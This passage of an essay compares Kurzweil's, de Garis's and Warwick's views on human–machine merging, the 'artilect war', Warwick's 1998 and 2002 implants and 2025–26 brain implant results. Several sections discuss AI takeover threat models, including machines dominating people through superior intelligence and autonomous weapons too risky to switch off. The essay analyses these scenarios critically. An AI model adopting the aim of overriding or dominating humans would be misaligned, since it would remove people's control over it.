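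Kurzweil doubts that governments could stop the process, though he allows that a worldwide totalitarian state might be able to. He compares objections to stem-cell research to stones in a stream that the water flows around. In de Garis's 2008 scenario, the Terrans have seized such a state before the killing starts, so the two men disagree partly about whether a world government is likely.

### The argument in public

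The BBC contrasted Kurzweil's hopes with de Garis's fears in "Human v2.0", an episode of its science series *Horizon* broadcast on 24 October 2006. In *Introducing humans version 2.0*, a summary for BBC News, James van der Pool (2006) described Kurzweil as taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until 2029, when computers would equal the brain and people could start to enhance themselves. He presented de Garis as a worried builder of artificial brains who warned that artilects might treat people "like mosquitoes; as pests". The article does not mention Terrans or a war between humans, so readers would have been left with the *Terminator* story that de Garis rejects.

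*BBC abandons science*, a review on the technology news site The Register, called the programme's futurists "four cranks" and compared the film to something the Church of Scientology might have made. The reviewer complained that nobody challenged Kurzweil, who also sold health supplements, and suggested that Roger Penrose and Mary Midgley could have contributed something more serious. The complaint about the choice of guests is fair, but calling people cranks does not show which of their premises is wrong.

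Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) follows Kurzweil on his travels and includes interviews with de Garis, Warwick and Goertzel. De Garis gives his warning about the war, but the film focuses on Kurzweil.

De Garis replied at more length in *The Coming Artilect War*, which first appeared in *Forbes* in 2009. He called Kurzweil "over-optimistic" and predicted a catastrophe. The war now involves the Cyborgs as well as the other two camps. His argument for an early Terran strike cleverly uses Kurzweil's confidence as part of the provocation. If the best-known advocate of merging says that resistance will soon be hopeless, people inclined to resist have a reason to act sooner.

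The article offers much less argument against Kurzweil's claim that there will be few Terrans. De Garis relies on the votes at his lectures, but he asked his audiences only whether they sympathised more with the Cosmists or the Terrans. They could not vote for becoming a Cyborg, which is what Kurzweil expects nearly everyone to do. A vote with that option would have tested Kurzweil's claim much better.

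Goertzel and de Garis were still debating the issue in 2026 at Future Day, an annual event about the future, with Adam Ford as moderator. The questions were whether an artilect war is inevitable, whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species, and "If we can't beat them, do we join them?" The two had discussed artificial general intelligence and the Singularity at the event the year before. The Lifeboat Foundation, which promotes work on risks to humanity's survival, published the announcement of the 2026 debate.

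In Kurzweil's version, people grow along with the machines, so there is never a separate group of machines to join. If the machines become superior first, people can merge with them only if the machines, or whoever controls them, agree. The Terrans would also have had to decide whether to fight before they knew whether they would be allowed to merge.

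## Warwick's case for upgrading as self-defence

Warwick agrees with Kurzweil that people should merge with machines, but largely out of fear. While Kurzweil expects a long series of welcome improvements, Warwick thinks that intelligent machines will probably take control if they develop separately, so people should build the machines' abilities into themselves first.

Warwick described the danger in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an essay that appeared the day after *March of the Machines*. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, even though many animals are stronger or faster. A machine could become more intelligent than people without being conscious or thinking as they do, and it would then dominate people in the same way. *Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000) quotes a more dramatic version from his book *QI*: "The sword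 of life is intelligence."

Warwick answers people who would simply switch the machines off with the example of a missile defence system that decides for itself when to respond. It might fire first, especially if the enemy had a similar system, and the side with the more intelligent system would win. Neither side could then safely switch off its own machines. He thinks the internet is already too large, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off.

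This argument is more convincing than the comparison with animals. Intelligence alone does not make anything want to dominate, but a weapons system already has a goal, and its owners have a strong reason to leave it running.

Warwick at first saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty", according to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines*. By 1999, in Salon's *Professor cyborg*, he was recommending implants and calling the work "a race against time". He later told the podcast host Luke Robert Mason, in *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, that without upgrading, the best people could hope for was to live as pets or in a zoo, and he advised, "if you can't beat them join them." He told Vice that researchers who just keep making machines more intelligent are the irresponsible ones.

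It is not entirely clear how joining the machines would protect anyone. Warwick sometimes suggests that if enough people upgrade, machines will never become a separate power. But according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, he also expects superintelligent machines to hold the highest positions in society, and thinks people will need implants to communicate with them. In that case, upgrading would only get people a better position under the machines.

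Implants could also make people easier to control. Warwick acknowledged in 2007 that one group might use implants to control another, and government officials had already asked him about implanting prisoners. If the machines are as dangerous as he fears, connecting people's brains to them seems a risky way to control the machines.

Warwick has motives besides self-defence. He is plainly excited by the idea of new senses and of communicating by thought. Deutsche Welle's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) quotes an essay in which he calls being born human "an accident of fate".

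### What would happen to everyone else

Warwick told Scientific American that people who refuse to upgrade would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. He asked Mason to imagine people with implants who communicate by thought, listening to an ordinary human make "silly noises" called speech. He said the people with implants would probably not pay much attention. He thinks computers have stretched society without splitting it, but that linking some brains to an AI network would divide it.

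Warwick also expects merging to change what people care about. After nine days with his first implant, he told Salon that when you link your brain to a computer, "your values and judgment will change." Kurzweil argues that AI will have human values because it will be part of us. If Warwick is right, that argument is much weaker, and the Terrans would have a better reason to distrust cyborgs than de Garis's arithmetic.

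All this supports de Garis's fear of a divided humanity. Warwick gives the Terrans a motive, since few people would accept the status of cattle. But he does not think they could fight a war. He told Vice that de Garis might be right that Terrans will exist, but that he could not see them "competing for five minutes" without the technology. He expects most people to upgrade under social pressure, as they did with mobile phones. He also points out that people who would once have been horrified by the idea of firing lasers into their eyes now pay for laser eye surgery.

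The phone comparison is weak because owning a phone doesn't require an operation. Eye surgery is a closer comparison, but it mostly gives people the sight that others already have. In a Pew survey, most Americans said they would not want a brain chip that improved their thinking, though they might change their minds if their friends had one.

Warwick's five minutes also depend on the upgraded already being far ahead. De Garis expects the Terrans to strike before then, and a grim joke in Warwick's own 1997 essay supports de Garis. If a superhuman with a thousand times the normal brain power were born, Warwick wrote, people could probably drop it into the Thames in concrete boots and sleep soundly afterwards. He meant that people had nothing to fear from biology, but he took for granted that they would kill a superior being while they still could, which is how de Garis's Terrans reason about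 Cyborgs.

Warwick expects an arms race among the upgraded as well, over who has the better brain and the better network. He calls this "a cyborg problem", but it might also affect unenhanced people living nearby.

### The 1998 and 2002 implants

In August 1998, a doctor put a 23-millimetre glass capsule under the skin of Warwick's left arm. It contained a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip, which answers a radio signal with an identifying code, like an office pass. For nine days, doors opened and lights came on as he walked around his department, and his computer greeted him by name. The device had exploded when his team tried to sterilise it in boiling water, so they heated it in an oven instead, and he took antibiotics, according to Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*.

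The chip worked as a door pass and had no connection to his nerves, so it could not affect his thinking. He still said he felt linked to the computer like a Siamese twin, and that losing the chip was like losing a friend. He had wanted to be a cyborg since reading Michael Crichton as a teenager, which may have influenced how he felt.

The second experiment was much more serious. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it ran from 14 March to 18 June 2002. Surgeons inserted an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, which carries movement signals to the hand and sensations back from it. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes 22 wires leading from the array, so most electrodes cannot have had their own. Warwick (2007) explained that he used the arm partly because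 it was safer than the brain. The surgeons practised on supermarket meat, and one warned him that he could still lose the use of his hand.

When Warwick moved his hand, a computer read the signals in his nerve and made a robot hand move too. Sensors on the robot hand measured force and slipping, and the computer sent pulses back into his nerve. Blindfolded, he used these pulses to grip an object with the right amount of force. He also controlled the robot hand in Reading over the internet from New York, about 3,400 miles away. In another test, he steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand.

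Warwick and colleagues found no infection, no noticeable loss of feeling or movement, and no measurable lasting harm. They removed the array because the connection through his skin was wearing out. His response to the pulses improved considerably during the trial, which suggests he was learning to interpret them. This result probably supports his larger argument most, because upgrading depends on the brain learning to use unfamiliar signals. He also connected an ultrasonic sensor to the implant and said it gave him an accurate sense of distance.

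His wife, Irena, joined him for one test. For an afternoon, she had three wires in her arm, inserted through tiny incisions above her wrist. When she moved her hand, a computer detected the signal in her nerve and sent it over the internet to a second computer, which passed it by radio to his implant. He felt a pulse for each movement, a tingle like a mild electric shock.

Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004), in *Thought communication and control*, call this a first step using "radiotelegraphy", which is a good description. The couple could exchange a code, but they could have done that by tapping each other on the arm. The signals also did not pass directly between their brains. When Christopher James announced a "true brain to brain" link at the University of Southampton in 2009, he credited Warwick with the earlier link between nervous systems. Even a later brain-to-brain experiment,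 described in Lab Online's *A meeting of the minds*, managed only two bits a minute, or about 70 minutes per word.

The 2002 experiment showed that a healthy person could operate a machine through a nerve, and feel something back, for three months without apparent harm. Its only long-term subject was Warwick, who also led the research. The experiment did not show that implants can make anyone more intelligent, because the computer never helped Warwick remember, calculate or reason. It carried out movements that his brain had already chosen and gave him sensations that his brain had to interpret. Controlling a hand in another country was a new ability, but it was no more a sign of increased intelligence than making a telephone call is.

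### Whether de Garis was right to call him a Terran

De Garis met Warwick at a debate in Zurich on 22 March 2000 and asked whether he was a Terran or a Cosmist. According to de Garis's account, which survives in a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article *Hugo de Garis*, Warwick said he was against building artilects, and de Garis "felt a shiver" go up his spine. The exchange reminded him of the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, rival Russian socialists whose intellectual quarrel he saw as the start of a civil war. He announced on his website that he had fired the "first shot" of the artilect war, with himself as the Cosmist and Warwick as the Terran.

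The story depends on de Garis's word, but the answer he reports fits what Warwick said elsewhere. Warwick opposed building independent superhuman machines, and a Terran might support his proposed treaty. But de Garis's Terrans would want to kill him because he also wanted to become part machine, which makes him a Cyborg in de Garis's later scheme, as the Wikipedia article points out.

De Garis had offered Warwick only two choices. But someone who fears independent machines and welcomes implants could support the Terrans' ban on such machines and still want to upgrade. If many people held both views, the camps might be much less stable than de Garis expects. De Garis's historical comparison is also shaky, because the Bolsheviks' main enemies in the Russian civil war were the White armies, and most Mensheviks did not fight for the Whites.

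Both men later appeared in Ken Gumbs's documentary *Building Gods* (2006). Scientific American dates it to 2003, but that is probably too early. Reel Chicago's *Feature doc "It's Called the Future" looks into the implications* describes what seems to be the same film under a working title. At the time of the article, Gumbs had already filmed de Garis, still planned to film Warwick in England, and hoped to finish by mid-2005. An unsigned description posted with the film says that de Garis admitted people and machines might merge and avoid the split, but "seemed embarrassed" to say so. He had called the idea naive at the start of the 2001 draft, but took it more seriously by the end.

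Warwick's phrase "hellish nightmare", which reportedly comes from the back cover of de Garis's 2005 book, more likely describes how terrible the future could be than dismisses de Garis's view of it. Publishers do not usually put rebuttals on back covers. The accompanying comparison to the *Terminator* films can make the phrase sound dismissive, but Warwick told Vice that the *Terminator* scenario was realistic.

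### The objections of other researchers

In December 2000, the committee of Britain's largest AI society publicly objected to Warwick's upcoming Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a well-known series for children. Colton's *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (2000), written for the committee, compared him to an astrologer who borrows from astronomy. Colton wrote that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions and that the society preferred not to make long-term forecasts. Colton added that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have worked as well as the 1998 chip.

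The remark about the badge is hard to answer. The appeal to majority opinion has become less convincing. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Warwick told Salon in 1999 that some computer scientists had their heads in the sand, and he was right that they could not rule out the danger just because people write the programs.

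His dates were much less reliable, and they varied so widely that one of them may well turn out to be about right. The description of his 1997 book says robots could be as intelligent as humans within ten years, which did not happen. In 1999 he expected machines to match the power of human brains in 20 to 30 years, which looks far better in 2026. He told Mason that the takeover scenario in the book was set in 2050. According to an early report in The Independent, he said a takeover could begin by the end of the 21st century.

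Inman Harvey, an AI researcher at the University of Sussex, told Selim and Drinkell that Warwick was "more of a buffoon" than a charlatan because he seemed to believe his own predictions. Warwick went to Sussex in May 2002 to lecture on when cyborgs would rule the world (University of Sussex, 2002). New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) quotes Nick Donaldson of University College London, who thought the nerve implant would contribute nothing to neuroscience. But Philip Kennedy, who had put electrodes in patients' brains, defended Warwick, arguing that any observation in such a new field was valuable, especially one on a human.

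The most substantial objection came from the neuroscientist John Chapin, who had steered rats by stimulating their brains. He expected implants to help paralysed people but thought that sending thoughts from one brain to another was "effectively impossible", because simple movements have a fairly definite place in the brain while abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout it. Warwick replied that it might be extremely difficult, but that he could not understand how anyone could call it impossible. He argued that the brain adapts to new signals and that few people had predicted the internet. This is a fair answer to the claim that it is impossible, but it doesn't give people much reason to rely on the technology as a defence.

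In *Kevin Warwick*, an interview by Danaylov (2010), Warwick asked why Kurzweil had not yet experimented with implants. He made the same friendly challenge in Vice, where he called Kurzweil "a guru" and said that practical experience mattered. But no implant available in 2010 would have made Kurzweil more intelligent, so he could sensibly wait. Warwick has found it difficult to go further himself. He had hoped to have a sensor in his brain by 2015, and when he spoke to Mason some years after the Danaylov interview, he still wanted a brain implant next. Surgeons are understandably reluctant to operate on a healthy brain.

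### What implants can do in 2025 and 2026

More than a million people have cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve. Far fewer have a brain–computer interface that reads signals from inside the skull. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded to build such devices, reported 12 people with its implant in September 2025 and 21 participants in its trials by January 2026. The participants have severe paralysis, mostly from spinal injuries or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The implant lets them use a computer by thinking about moving.

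Other implants restore speech. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in his brain. When he tried to speak, a computer put the words on a screen at about 32 a minute, with 97.5 per cent accuracy. In 2025, the same laboratory turned his brain signals into a synthetic voice almost instantly, though listeners could understand only about 60 per cent of the words. This is a remarkable improvement for someone who can barely speak, but most healthy people talk at around 150 words a minute.

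Data rates show the same gap. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in a cursor test in 2024, while the company's engineers got about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Better electrodes may not help a healthy person much, because the brain seems to be slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at roughly 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same speed, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

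Warwick could object that this measures what people can express, and that direct communication might draw on much more, but nobody has shown that it does. The closest thing to an intellectual upgrade so far may be a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They recorded activity in patients' hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, and then stimulated it with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. But these patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and they already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

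Upgrading seems unlikely to keep pace with AI. AI models improve greatly within months, while a new brain implant needs years of trials. People can also use AI through a screen, without surgery, and already get most of what a 10-bit connection could give them. But a screen does not let them control a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow.

If victory goes to the side whose system decides first, as in Warwick's own missile example, each side would be tempted to leave the human out. Even with a much faster connection, a commander with an implant would be slower than a machine that does not have to wait for a human brain. Upgrading would protect people only if they also agreed to limit independent machines, as Warwick had proposed in 1997.

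AI might also speed up the development of implants, perhaps enormously. But if people need superhuman machines to design their upgrades, they will have to survive alongside those machines until the upgrades let them catch up.
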